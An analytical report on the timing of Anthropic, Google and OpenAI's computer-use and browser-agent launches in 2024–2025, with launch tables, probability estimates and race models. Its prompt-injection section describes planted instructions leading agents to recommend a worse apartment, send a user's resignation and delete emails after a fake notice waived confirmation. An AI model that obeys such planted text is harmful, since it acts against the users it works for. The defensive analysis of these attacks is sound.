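# How Anthropic, Google and OpenAI timed their computer-use and browser agents, 2024–2025

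## What screen-controlling agents do, and what it means to answer a rival

A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads screenshots and operates software with mouse and keyboard actions. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser. Three American developers released such agents between October 2024 and the end of 2025: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Some of the releases came within weeks of one another, so the companies may have been answering each other. Whether they were depends partly on what the products did and how much could go wrong with them, and partly on what should count as an answer.

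By the end of 2025, browser agents were a recognised class of product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agentic systems, lists them alongside chatbots with agentic tools and enterprise agents. They appeal commercially because they need no cooperation from the websites they visit. An ordinary program can deal with a website directly only if the owner offers an interface for programs (an API), and many everyday jobs, such as filling in a form, still have to be done through the visible page. An agent that uses the screen as a person does can attempt those jobs too.

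### The working loop

All these agents run on a loop, which Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) sets out step by step. The model receives the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions, then proposes an action, typically clicking a point on the screen or typing text. Separate software carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model with the current web address. The loop repeats until the task is complete, an error occurs, or the user or a safety check stops it. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which describes the model behind the company's first browser agent, Operator, divides the same cycle into perception, reasoning and action. In the reasoning stage, the model writes out its thinking about the current and earlier screenshots before choosing an action.

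Pointing was hard because a click needs coordinates, and the software developer Willison (2024) noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not reliably supply them. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that the company addressed this by training Claude to count how many pixels the cursor must travel to reach its target. The agent also sees the screen as a series of stills, which Anthropic likened to a flipbook, so it misses notifications that appear and vanish between screenshots. The late-2026 version of Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, still warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

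Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a case of watermelon-flavoured soda from a supermarket's website. The first screenshot shows the shop's home page. The model proposes a click on the search box, the software clicks, and the next screenshot shows a cursor in the box. The model proposes typing the name of the drink, and the next screenshot shows a page of results. The model reads the flavours, can sizes and prices, picks a product, adds it to the basket and goes to the checkout, which requires a password and a card number. OpenAI designed Operator to stop at this point and ask the user to take over the browser, and it takes no screenshots of what the user enters (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). The user then hands back control, and the model continues to the last page. Before pressing the button that places the order, it asks for a confirmation, a pause in which the user approves or refuses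 the action. If the user approves, the button is clicked, and a screenshot with an order number ends the loop.

That takes perhaps a dozen rounds, and any of them can go wrong. OpenAI gave its model a similar errand ten times, checking Target for a deal on watermelon soda, and counted nine successes. A house search with several conditions succeeded three times in ten. OpenAI's list of mistakes to expect includes buying the wrong item, along with making a typo in an email and permanently deleting an important document. The confirmation is meant to catch such errors, but it works only if the user reads what is on the screen.

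### Whose computer the agent uses

The damage a mistake or an attack can do depends a good deal on whose machine the agent operates. Anthropic's October 2024 release was a developer interface. The customer's program sends screenshots to Claude, receives commands and runs them on a computer the customer supplies. Willison tried it in a Docker container, an isolated software environment, with a Linux desktop and a few applications. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model in the same form a year later.

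An attacker who hijacks an agent in a nearly empty container can do little beyond damaging the container and misusing its internet connection. The danger grows with whatever the customer adds, especially passwords. Anthropic tells developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and warns that logins make a bad outcome more likely. At launch, it also recommended virtual machines over users' own PCs, according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the independent AI Agent Index. The entry lists no restrictions on customers or usage, so each developer could decide whether to follow these precautions.

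With Operator, in January 2025, OpenAI supplied the computer as well. The agent worked in a browser on the company's servers while the user watched through a website. It couldn't reach the user's files or existing logins, and could use only accounts the user signed into during a session. Those logins can outlast the task, so Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, advised starting a fresh session for each job and wiping it straight after any payment. Hosting also helps with safety because the company can see what its agent is doing and block a site or pause a task centrally.

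A browser agent that works inside the user's own logged-in browser gives up most of that separation. Anthropic piloted one in August 2025 as an extension, Claude for Chrome, and OpenAI built one into its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October. The existing logins are much of the attraction. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) cites internal dashboards and vendor portals that Claude could not otherwise reach. But the agent can then also reach the user's email and documents. Anthropic's safety guidance warns that the extension's screenshots capture whatever is visible in the active tab, including private information about other people. *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the company's announcement of the pilot, lists deleted files, stolen data and financial transactions as possible results of an attack.

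Atlas also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, approved of that mode but found the logged-in one frightening, largely because it leaves ordinary users to judge which sites are safe enough.

These differences matter for any comparison of dates. Google's developer model and OpenAI's Atlas came out in the same month, but Google's model was a component for programmers, while Atlas was a finished browser for consumers. They fit only loosely the definition of a matched pair, which is two releases of the same kind of product within a short interval.

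### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example. A user asks an AI to research apartments that meet certain criteria, but one listing contains a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to choose that apartment, whatever the user prefers. The AI obeys and recommends a mediocre apartment. This works because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents together as text, and can't reliably distinguish the words it should obey from the rest.

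A chatbot that searches the web can make the same mistake, but its output is usually advice that a person must then act on. An agent may act without that human check. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives two reasons why browser agents increase the risk. Hostile text can reach them from almost anywhere, including attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts, and they can do much of what the user can do. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses, and it came up with an email that told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

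Confirmations help, but attackers can target them too. In a test before its new defences were in place, Anthropic found that Claude deleted a user's emails because of a message that posed as a security notice and said no further confirmation was necessary. Defences can also stop harmless tasks. Willison reproduces a screenshot in which Operator halted over the sentence "I can assist with any user request", which the user had typed as a meme caption.

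OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Anthropic has since reported far lower injection rates, the share of test attacks that succeed, than it measured in 2025. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is still a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining gap. If he is right, no company could have declared its browser agent fully safe at any point in 2024 or 2025, and choosing a release date meant deciding how much risk to accept and for how many users. A rival's announcement could sway that decision more easily than it could sway a test with a fixed pass mark.

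### What counts as a response

In this report, a launch counts as a response to a rival if its date, wording or safeguards would have been different had the rival announced nothing. The rival's announcement may affect some of these and not others. A company might keep its planned date but rewrite the announcement, or bring the date forward and cut the testing to fit. How long the product had been in development doesn't settle whether the launch was a response, because a company can release a frontier model a week early even though it took much longer to build.

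OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is a model rather than an agent, but it makes a good test case because there is evidence on both sides. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", an order to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Before GPT-5.2 came out, TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had planned the model for later in December and was hurrying it out because of Gemini 3. 9to5Mac cited reporting by Tom Warren of The Verge, whose sources gave a date of 9 December and described the model as OpenAI's first response to Google's. The two stories may well rely on the same sources, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. OpenAI released the model on 11 December.

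That day OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told journalists that the code red "helps with the release of this model" but was not why the model was coming out that week, Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. The company had worked on the model for many months, and outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, so it would have existed before the code red.

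Most of this is compatible with Warren's story. OpenAI had been developing GPT-5.2 for months, so it did not build the model in answer to Gemini 3, but Gemini 3 could still have affected the launch date. Only Simo's remark about the particular week contradicts the earlier reports, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in not looking rushed. Warren's sources missed the date by just two days, so they probably knew the plans, though they may not have known the reason for the date. It seems more likely than not that Gemini 3 brought the launch forward by a few days to a few weeks.

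### Other reasons for launches to coincide

A company that expects a rival's announcement may also launch first. This is strictly pre-emption rather than a response, since the rival has not yet announced anything. The order of the dates can then mislead, because the expected later announcement prompted the earlier launch. OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model in May 2024, just before Google's annual conference, and Palazzolo and Huang suggested in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’* that this may have drawn some attention away from Google. OpenAI would not have needed a leak to time the launch this way, since companies publish the dates of such conferences well in advance.

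Launches can cluster because of fixed calendars, without any rivalry. If two companies save products for yearly events held in the same season, those products will arrive together every year.

A common cause is something that leads several companies to act at about the same time, such as better base models. The agents of 2024 and 2025 all needed models that could read a screen and identify where to click. Anthropic had that ability by October 2024, and Willison thought Google's Gemini, which could already draw boxes around objects in an image, might have had something like it earlier. Once several laboratories have this ability, they are likely to release products within a year or so of each other, whether or not they are watching their competitors. Companies outside the leading three should then launch at about the same time too, and Perplexity and Microsoft were working on browser agents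 in 2025. But they compete for the same users, so their work fits either a common cause or a wider race.

The remaining explanation is readiness, meaning that each company released its agent once it did the tasks and resisted misuse well enough. In October 2024, Anthropic gave an unusual version of this reasoning. It argued that it was better to introduce computer use while its models still needed only AI Safety Level 2 protections, a low tier on its own risk scale, so that it could begin addressing the safety problems before the stakes rose. This is an argument for releasing early, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the feature was slow and often made errors. The argument would apply equally if Anthropic had no rivals, and it does little to explain why the company chose one month over another.

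Several of these causes can affect one launch. A company may be ready to launch at some point within a few months, then choose the week in response to a competitor's plans. Fixing the date can then leave less time for safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that OpenAI's leadership set the May date for GPT-4o and that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests to meet it. The tests took one week. The Post's account came from three people familiar with the matter. It is good evidence that a deadline can compress testing, but much weaker evidence that Google influenced the date, because the sources described the pressure to meet the date and not why OpenAI chose it.

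### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Internal documents would be the best evidence. A schedule showing that a company moved its launch to an earlier date after a rival's announcement would come close to settling whether the launch was a response, because the company wrote the schedule to plan the work rather than to explain it afterwards.

Reports from named journalists with inside sources come next, provided they appeared before the launch. They give a date that readers can check, as Warren's did. They are weaker on motive, because anonymous sources have their own purposes and a launch makes a better story as a response to a rival than as part of a planned schedule.

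Company statements are weaker evidence, because the speaker has a stake in the answer. They count for more when they go against that interest, as when Simo admitted that the code red had helped. Anthropic's launch text for Claude for Chrome is harder to assess. Anthropic openly acknowledged that competition mattered, writing that browser agents from other developers were "already emerging" and that this made its work "especially urgent". But the urgent work was safety work, Anthropic named no rival product, and the release was a pilot with 1,000 users. The text is evidence that the state of the market influenced Anthropic, but hardly any evidence that a particular announcement changed the release date.

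Launching at about the same time is the weakest evidence that one company was answering another. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that the Chrome pilot followed in the footsteps of products from Perplexity, Google and Microsoft. That is a fair description of the order, but launches would be close together under each of the explanations above, so timing alone cannot show which is right. Similarity between products is only slightly better evidence. Willison noticed that Operator's screen, with a chat panel on the left and the live browser on the right, looked very similar to Anthropic's demonstration three months earlier. OpenAI may have borrowed the layout, but it is also the obvious way to arrange a conversation next to a browser, and OpenAI could have settled on it before Anthropic showed anything.

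## The launches in order, and whether they cluster more than chance

The significance of two rivals launching close together depends on how often that would happen by chance. A list of launch dates and a fixed rule for what to count are enough to estimate this roughly with simple arithmetic.

The table below covers launches from Anthropic's first release to the end of 2025. A limited release reaches only invited testers, selected developers, a capped number of users, or subscribers to a single plan. A general release is open to all developers or to several plans, even if the company calls it a beta or a preview. "New model" and "wider access" mark changes to a product that was already out.

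| Date | Company | Product | Form | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Computer use | Developer interface | General release |
| 11 Dec 2024 | Google | Project Mariner | Chrome extension | Limited release |
| 23 Jan 2025 | OpenAI | Operator | Browser on OpenAI's servers | Limited release |
| 11 Mar 2025 | OpenAI | Computer-use model | Developer interface | Limited release |
| 23 May 2025 | OpenAI | Operator | Browser on OpenAI's servers | New model (o3) |
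| 17 Jul 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Virtual computer inside ChatGPT | General release |
| 8 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Virtual computer inside ChatGPT | Wider access |
| 26 Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude for Chrome | Chrome extension | Limited release |
| 16 Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Claude for Chrome | Chrome extension | Wider access |
| 18 Sep 2025 | Google | Gemini in Chrome | Built into the browser | Announcement |
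| 29 Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Claude for Chrome | Chrome extension | Wider access |
| 7 Oct 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Developer interface | General release |
| 15 Oct 2025 | Anthropic | Claude for Chrome | Chrome extension | New model (Haiku 4.5) |
| 21 Oct 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | Browser for Mac | General release |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude for Chrome | Chrome extension | Wider access |
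| 18 Dec 2025 | Anthropic | Claude for Chrome | Chrome extension | Wider access |

### Entries that need explaining

The companies' own pages establish most of the dates. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the feature, which became available to developers the same day. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) is dated 23 January, the day the product was announced.

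Google unveiled Mariner alongside its Gemini 2.0 model, and Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* reported that only selected "trusted testers" could use it. Rivals could have known of it sooner, because The Information had described the project in October under the name Jarvis and an early version had appeared briefly in the Chrome Web Store in November.

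Anthropic gives two dates for the launch of Claude for Chrome. Its blog post is dated 25 August, while its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) put the launch on 26 August. The later date is almost certainly right, because Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, wrote on 26 August that Anthropic had announced the extension that day. According to the release notes, Anthropic then extended access to 10,000 Max plan subscribers on 16 September, the rest of the Max waitlist on 29 September, every Max subscriber on 24 November and all paid plans on 18 December.

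On 18 September, Google released Gemini in Chrome as an assistant that answers questions about the pages a user has open. Torres (2025), in *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features*, said the part that would act on web pages would come in "the coming months". The September date therefore counts as the announcement of a browser agent rather than its launch.

On 7 October, Google let outside developers build with its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model. According to Google DeepMind, versions of the model were already powering Mariner and some features of Google Search.

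In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4o-based model behind Operator with one based on o3, its reasoning model, but left the developers' version on GPT-4o. ChatGPT agent, launched in July, was a bigger change. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes it as combining Operator with deep research, the company's tool for writing reports from web sources. The new agent could also run code. Pro subscribers got it by the end of the first day and Plus and Team subscribers over the next few days, so some users may have got access several days after the launch date. Enterprise and education customers followed on 8 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes.

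### What became of the products in 2026

Anthropic kept both products. Its developer documentation still included computer use in late 2026, and Claude for Chrome, since renamed Claude in Chrome, became generally available that year.

Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026. Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026) reported that the technology was moving into Google's developer interface and another product, Gemini Agent. Early that year, Google had released auto browse, the promised feature that lets Gemini in Chrome act for the user, to US subscribers on two paid plans, according to its post *The new era of browsing*. On 24 June, Google began recommending Gemini 3.5 Flash in its documentation as the main model for computer use, in place of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API docs updates* (2026).

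OpenAI replaced all four of its products. It folded Operator into ChatGPT agent and shut the separate website. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, citing The Information, reported that ChatGPT agent fell from four million weekly paying users at launch to under one million within months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs people to ChatGPT Work, a broader work agent launched on 9 July 2026.

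OpenAI announced the end of Atlas on the same day, although it had been adding features to the browser as recently as March. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August as the day Atlas would stop working, less than ten months after its launch, and pointed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The model that OpenAI released to developers in March 2025 had a shutdown date of 23 July 2026, according to a *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum. In September OpenAI (2026) added computer use to its Agents API, this time in a browser that OpenAI hosts.

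The short lifespans of these products are weak evidence that OpenAI launched in a hurry. Most of their functions survived in successor products, and Google also retired Mariner, which it had first tested with a small group.

### The counting rule

A launch counts if one of the three companies first lets people outside the company use a new computer-use or browser agent. These are the eight rows marked as limited or general releases, four by OpenAI, two by Anthropic and two by Google. Announcements don't count, because nobody could use the product yet. New models and wider access don't count either, because the product was already out.

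ChatGPT agent is the debatable case, since it could be seen as an upgrade of Operator. It counts as a separate launch here because it worked on a full virtual computer and reached far more people. Leaving it out would not bring any of the other launches closer together.

The rule for what counts as a launch has to be set before counting, because small changes to it can create matches. For example, Anthropic's expansion to 10,000 users came two days before Google's Chrome announcement. Counting both would show two rivals launching in the same week, but neither event is a launch under the rule above.

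### The chance calculation

Suppose rivals make n launches in a period of T days, and take one further launch whose date has nothing to do with theirs. Rivals launch at an average rate of n/T per day, so the w days before that launch contain nw/T of their launches on average. If the rivals' dates are random too, the probability that those days contain none is about e^(−nw/T), where e is the constant 2.718. The probability that they contain at least one, so that the launch appears to follow a rival's within w days, is about

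1 − e^(−nw/T)

The period from 22 October 2024 to 31 December 2025 is 436 days, counting both ends. With eight launches by rivals and a window of a week, nw/T is 8 × 7 / 436, or 0.128, and the probability is about 12%. That figure applies to an outside company such as Perplexity, since all eight launches were by its rivals. Anthropic and Google each faced six launches by rivals, which gives about 9%, and OpenAI faced four, which gives about 6%.

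The first launch in the table has no earlier launch to compare it with, so seven remain to be tested. The gap since a rival's most recent launch was 50 days for Project Mariner, 43 for Operator, 90 for OpenAI's model for developers, 218 for ChatGPT agent, 40 for Claude for Chrome, 42 for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and 14 for Atlas. The sum of the seven probabilities is the number of matches expected by chance, which the next table compares with the number that occurred.

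| Window after a rival's launch | Matches expected by chance | Matches found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.5 | 0 |
| 14 days | 1.0 | 1 |
| 30 days | 2.0 | 1 |
| 50 days | 3.0 | 5 |

No company launched within a week of a rival. Atlas is the only match within two weeks, and chance would produce about one. Within a month, there are slightly fewer matches than random dates would produce. By this rule, the launches do not cluster over these short periods.

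The last row looks more interesting, but its pattern could be due to chance. Four of the seven gaps are between 40 and 50 days, roughly what we would see if companies typically needed about six weeks to answer a rival. But five or more matches out of seven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Even that probability is too low, because the 50-day window was chosen after seeing the gaps, when it is usually possible to find a window that looks unusual.

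### Looser rules find more matches

Counting all sixteen rows of the first table produces two matches within a week. Google made its Chrome announcement two days after Anthropic's expansion, and OpenAI launched Atlas six days after Anthropic changed the default model in its Chrome extension. It seems very unlikely that OpenAI launched a browser in response to that change. Chance would produce about 2.3 matches, so the looser rule yields more matches than the stricter one, but no more than expected by chance.

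Google promoted Mariner again at its I/O conference, which opened on 20 May 2025 and which Digital Trends mistakes for the product's debut. If the list included that event, Operator's change of model would come three days after a rival's event, and the count would rise to three, against an expected 2.6.

The odds also depend on which companies are counted. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) describes a "slew" of agent announcements at the end of 2024, including Microsoft's Copilot agents. If Microsoft, Perplexity and others added four launches to the period, the number of rival launches would double from four to eight, and OpenAI's chance of a match within a week would rise from 6% to 12%.

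Press coverage often uses an even looser rule, counting any product news from a rival. Suppose rivals put out 60 items of news in the 436 days, or roughly one a week. The formula then gives a probability of about 62% that a launch on a random date follows one of them within seven days, so a match of this kind is more likely than not by chance. Counting news from the seven days after the launch as well doubles the window and raises the probability to about 85%.

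For example, Silicon Republic noted that Operator's launch coincided with Anthropic's release of Citations, a feature that gives references for Claude's answers. The two products have little in common. With 60 items of news, the chance that at least one falls on any given day is about 13%. The true figure is probably higher, because companies don't launch on random days of the week. All eight launches counted above fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and if the other news did too, the chance of a same-day coincidence would be about 27%.

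### How little eight launches can show

The lack of launches clustered close together is weak evidence that the companies weren't responding to each other, because the test would miss most such responses. Random dates would produce at least one match within a week about 42% of the time, and two about 9% of the time. Chance would become a poor explanation only with three matches out of seven, which has a probability of about 1%.

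If rivalry had pulled a quarter of the launches to within a week of a competitor's, there would be three or more matches, including accidental ones, only about 37% of the time. A test like this would therefore miss a fairly strong effect nearly two times in three.

A one-week or two-week window would also miss some responses. GPT-5.2, the best-documented case, appeared 23 days after Gemini 3. Counting only launches that follow a rival's would miss pre-emptive ones, as GPT-4o's may have been.

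### Why a cluster would not identify its cause

The formula assumes that companies launch at a steady rate, but they didn't. After OpenAI's release for developers in March 2025, there were no counted launches for 128 days. Four of the eight then came in the 97 days from 17 July to 21 October. This uneven pace may be chance, but a common cause such as better base models could also explain it.

Launches fall close together more often in a busy period, even if no company is reacting to a rival. For example, the gap between Atlas and the rival launch before it looks mildly unusual against the full 436 days but is ordinary for that summer and autumn. Over the full period, an OpenAI launch on a random date has about a 12% chance of following a rival's within two weeks. In the busy 97 days, when rivals made two launches, the chance is about 25%.

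Even strong clustering would be as consistent with a common cause as with companies responding to each other, because release dates don't show what a company would have done without its rival's announcement.

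## How a rival's announcement can change a launch decision

A simple model can show in which direction a rival's announcement should shift a launch decision, and how each kind of shift would affect the launch date and the safeguards. Its figures are illustrative and don't describe any actual company.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a company has a working agent and must decide how many more days to test it. Each day of delay costs c in lost users, revenue or attention. If the company released the agent today, there would be a probability p₀ of a serious incident, such as a widespread prompt-injection attack, which would cost the company L. Testing for t days cuts that probability to p₀·e^(−kt), where k is the rate at which testing and fixing remove risk. The total expected cost is

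c·t + L·p₀·e^(−kt)

The first term grows by c every day. The second shrinks by k·L·p₀·e^(−kt) a day, which is a lot at the start and less later, once the team has fixed the easy problems. The company should go on testing until a day's reduction in expected harm is worth only c. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the best date:

t* = (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·L/c)

The expected harm remaining at that date is c/k. If k·p₀·L is less than c, even the first day of testing isn't worth its cost, and the company should launch at once.

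If k is 0.02 a day, testing halves the risk about every 35 days. If the expected harm today is $100 million and delay costs $500,000 a day, the best launch date is day 69, with $25 million of expected harm remaining. If delay costs $1 million a day instead, the best date is day 35, with $50 million remaining. The size of that shift depends only on k. At this k, doubling c brings the launch forward by about 35 days, provided it was at least that far away, and doubles the remaining expected harm.

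OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved suggests adding to the model a risk that testing can't remove. The extra harm is the same on every launch date, so it doesn't change t*, but it could affect whether to release the agent at all.

### What a rival's launch does to the sum

A rival's launch can raise c, most obviously if users start leaving for the new product. But it can also lower c. Suppose the prestige of being first is worth $25 million, and a rival has a 1% chance each day of launching first. Waiting then costs roughly $250,000 a day in expected lost prestige, in addition to the other costs of delay. Once a rival has launched, this cost disappears, and the company has less reason to hurry.

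The rival's launch can also change L. If reporters and security researchers criticize the rival's product, a second company can expect harsher treatment for the same mistake, which raises L. If the product has visible flaws and few people mind, an incident will seem normal for the technology, and L falls.

In the model, the chance of an incident at the best launch date is c/(kL), which gives the following predictions.

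| Effect of the rival's launch | Change in the model | Best date | Chance of an incident at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws users away | c doubles | 35 days earlier | Doubles |
| Takes the prize for being first | c halves | 35 days later | Halves |
| Attracts criticism | L doubles | 35 days later | Halves |
| Makes the risk seem normal | L halves | 35 days earlier | Doubles |

Losing users and seeing the risk as normal have the same effect on the launch date and the risk, so it's impossible to tell from launch records which one occurred. But they differ in who bears the harm. L is the company's loss from an incident, and a more forgiving press can reduce it without reducing users' losses. If L halves and users' losses per incident stay the same, the company's expected loss at launch remains c/k, while the expected harm to users doubles.

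Pressure from a rival should be easier to tell apart from a common cause, such as a better base model. Suppose a better model doubles k, so each day of testing removes risk twice as fast. In the example, the best launch date moves from day 69 to day 52, and the remaining harm falls from $25 million to $12.5 million. Better technology can therefore make a launch both earlier and safer, whereas a rival that raises c makes it earlier and riskier. Outsiders can rarely use this test, because they seldom know what the company had planned.

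The model also predicts how soon a response should follow. If a rival launches on day 50 and doubles c, the best launch date becomes day 35, which has already passed, so the company should launch immediately. If the rival launches on day 10, the company should still wait until day 35, 25 days after the rival. A search for launches within a week of each other would catch only the quick response and miss any company that a rival had caused to wait.

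A company can pre-empt a rival at little extra cost if it launches close to the best date, because the savings from a shorter delay nearly cancel the extra risk. Launching on day 50 instead of day 69 adds only about $2 million to the company's total expected cost, and a modest prize for being first would cover that. But the expected harm at launch rises from $25 million to $37 million. I would take the exact figures lightly, but in models like this, total expected cost generally changes little near the best date.

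A company can also release in stages. Suppose a preview reaches a tenth of the eventual users, and so has a tenth of the expected harm, but avoids a fifth of the daily loss from delay because it gets the product into the news. If the company applies the same rule to each stage, it releases the preview on day 35 and the full product on about day 75. A limited release is therefore a reasonable response to a rival when publicity matters more than the number of users.

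Real companies can only guess at p₀ and k, and they keep fixing a product after release. L may also change over time. Anthropic argued for releasing computer use early on the assumption that mistakes do more harm as models improve. OpenAI's reported delay of its first agent would fit a high estimate of L·p₀.

### The race to the precipice

In the delay model, the rival's behaviour is fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead model competitors who each choose their precautions based on what the others will do. Their model describes a race to build the first transformative AI, but they suggest it also applies to other technology races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

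In their model, n teams compete. Each has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest x − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − E, where E is enmity. At E = 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at E = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety.

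Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level s. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·E. It also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because the team wins one time in n and is then slightly more likely to cause a disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(nE). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose total safety.

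Weaker teams take bigger risks when each team knows only its own capability. If everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the gap between the top two teams. The leader can be only so careful before the second team has a reason to undercut it on safety, and that limit equals the gap divided by the level of enmity, E. With full enmity (E = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time.

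With μ = 2 and full enmity, except in the last column, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Capabilities each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 3 teams, E = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own | 33% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% | 32% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race in this model more dangerous. Ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public information, and public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when information is private and μ is high, because a larger field then makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

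A product launch gives rivals some of this information. If it shows that the leader's competitors are close behind, the model predicts that the leader will be less careful. If it shows a large gap, the leader can be more careful. On average, this information increases the danger, but a particular announcement could reduce it.

The model fits browser agents poorly in other ways. In the model, the race ends when one team wins, but seven more launches followed Anthropic's first release within a year. The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. A company whose agent leaks a customer's email takes most of the blame itself, so it has a reason for caution that the model leaves out. Safety is also partly a matter of quality, because an agent that obeys strangers' instructions is a worse product.

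Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike in their model, teams might have only vague information about one another, differ in their enmities, or adjust their precautions gradually. They also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach agreements. A natural extension would add a regulator that enforces a minimum s, which would cap the chance of disaster at 1 − s whatever the teams knew.

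### Company rules that mention rivals

Companies can also set themselves a minimum, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that allow for what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, sets out the safeguards the company requires before it deploys models with dangerous capabilities, which the framework divides into two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support that last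 claim.

OpenAI stated this more briefly in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025): "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

The conditions limit a downward spiral. Two companies cannot each be more protective than the other, so if both followed this clause, they could not keep undercutting each other. But a careless third company could give both grounds to relax their safeguards to a level just above its own.

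Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This is part of the ordinary review, and the framework does not separately require OpenAI to acknowledge it publicly.

Anthropic's rules have referred to rivals since 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how they changed. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor bringing on a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. If it did, it would also press the US government to act.

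Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, took effect on 24 February 2026 and made competitors much more prominent. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on rivals:

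- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.
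- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

For now, "highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

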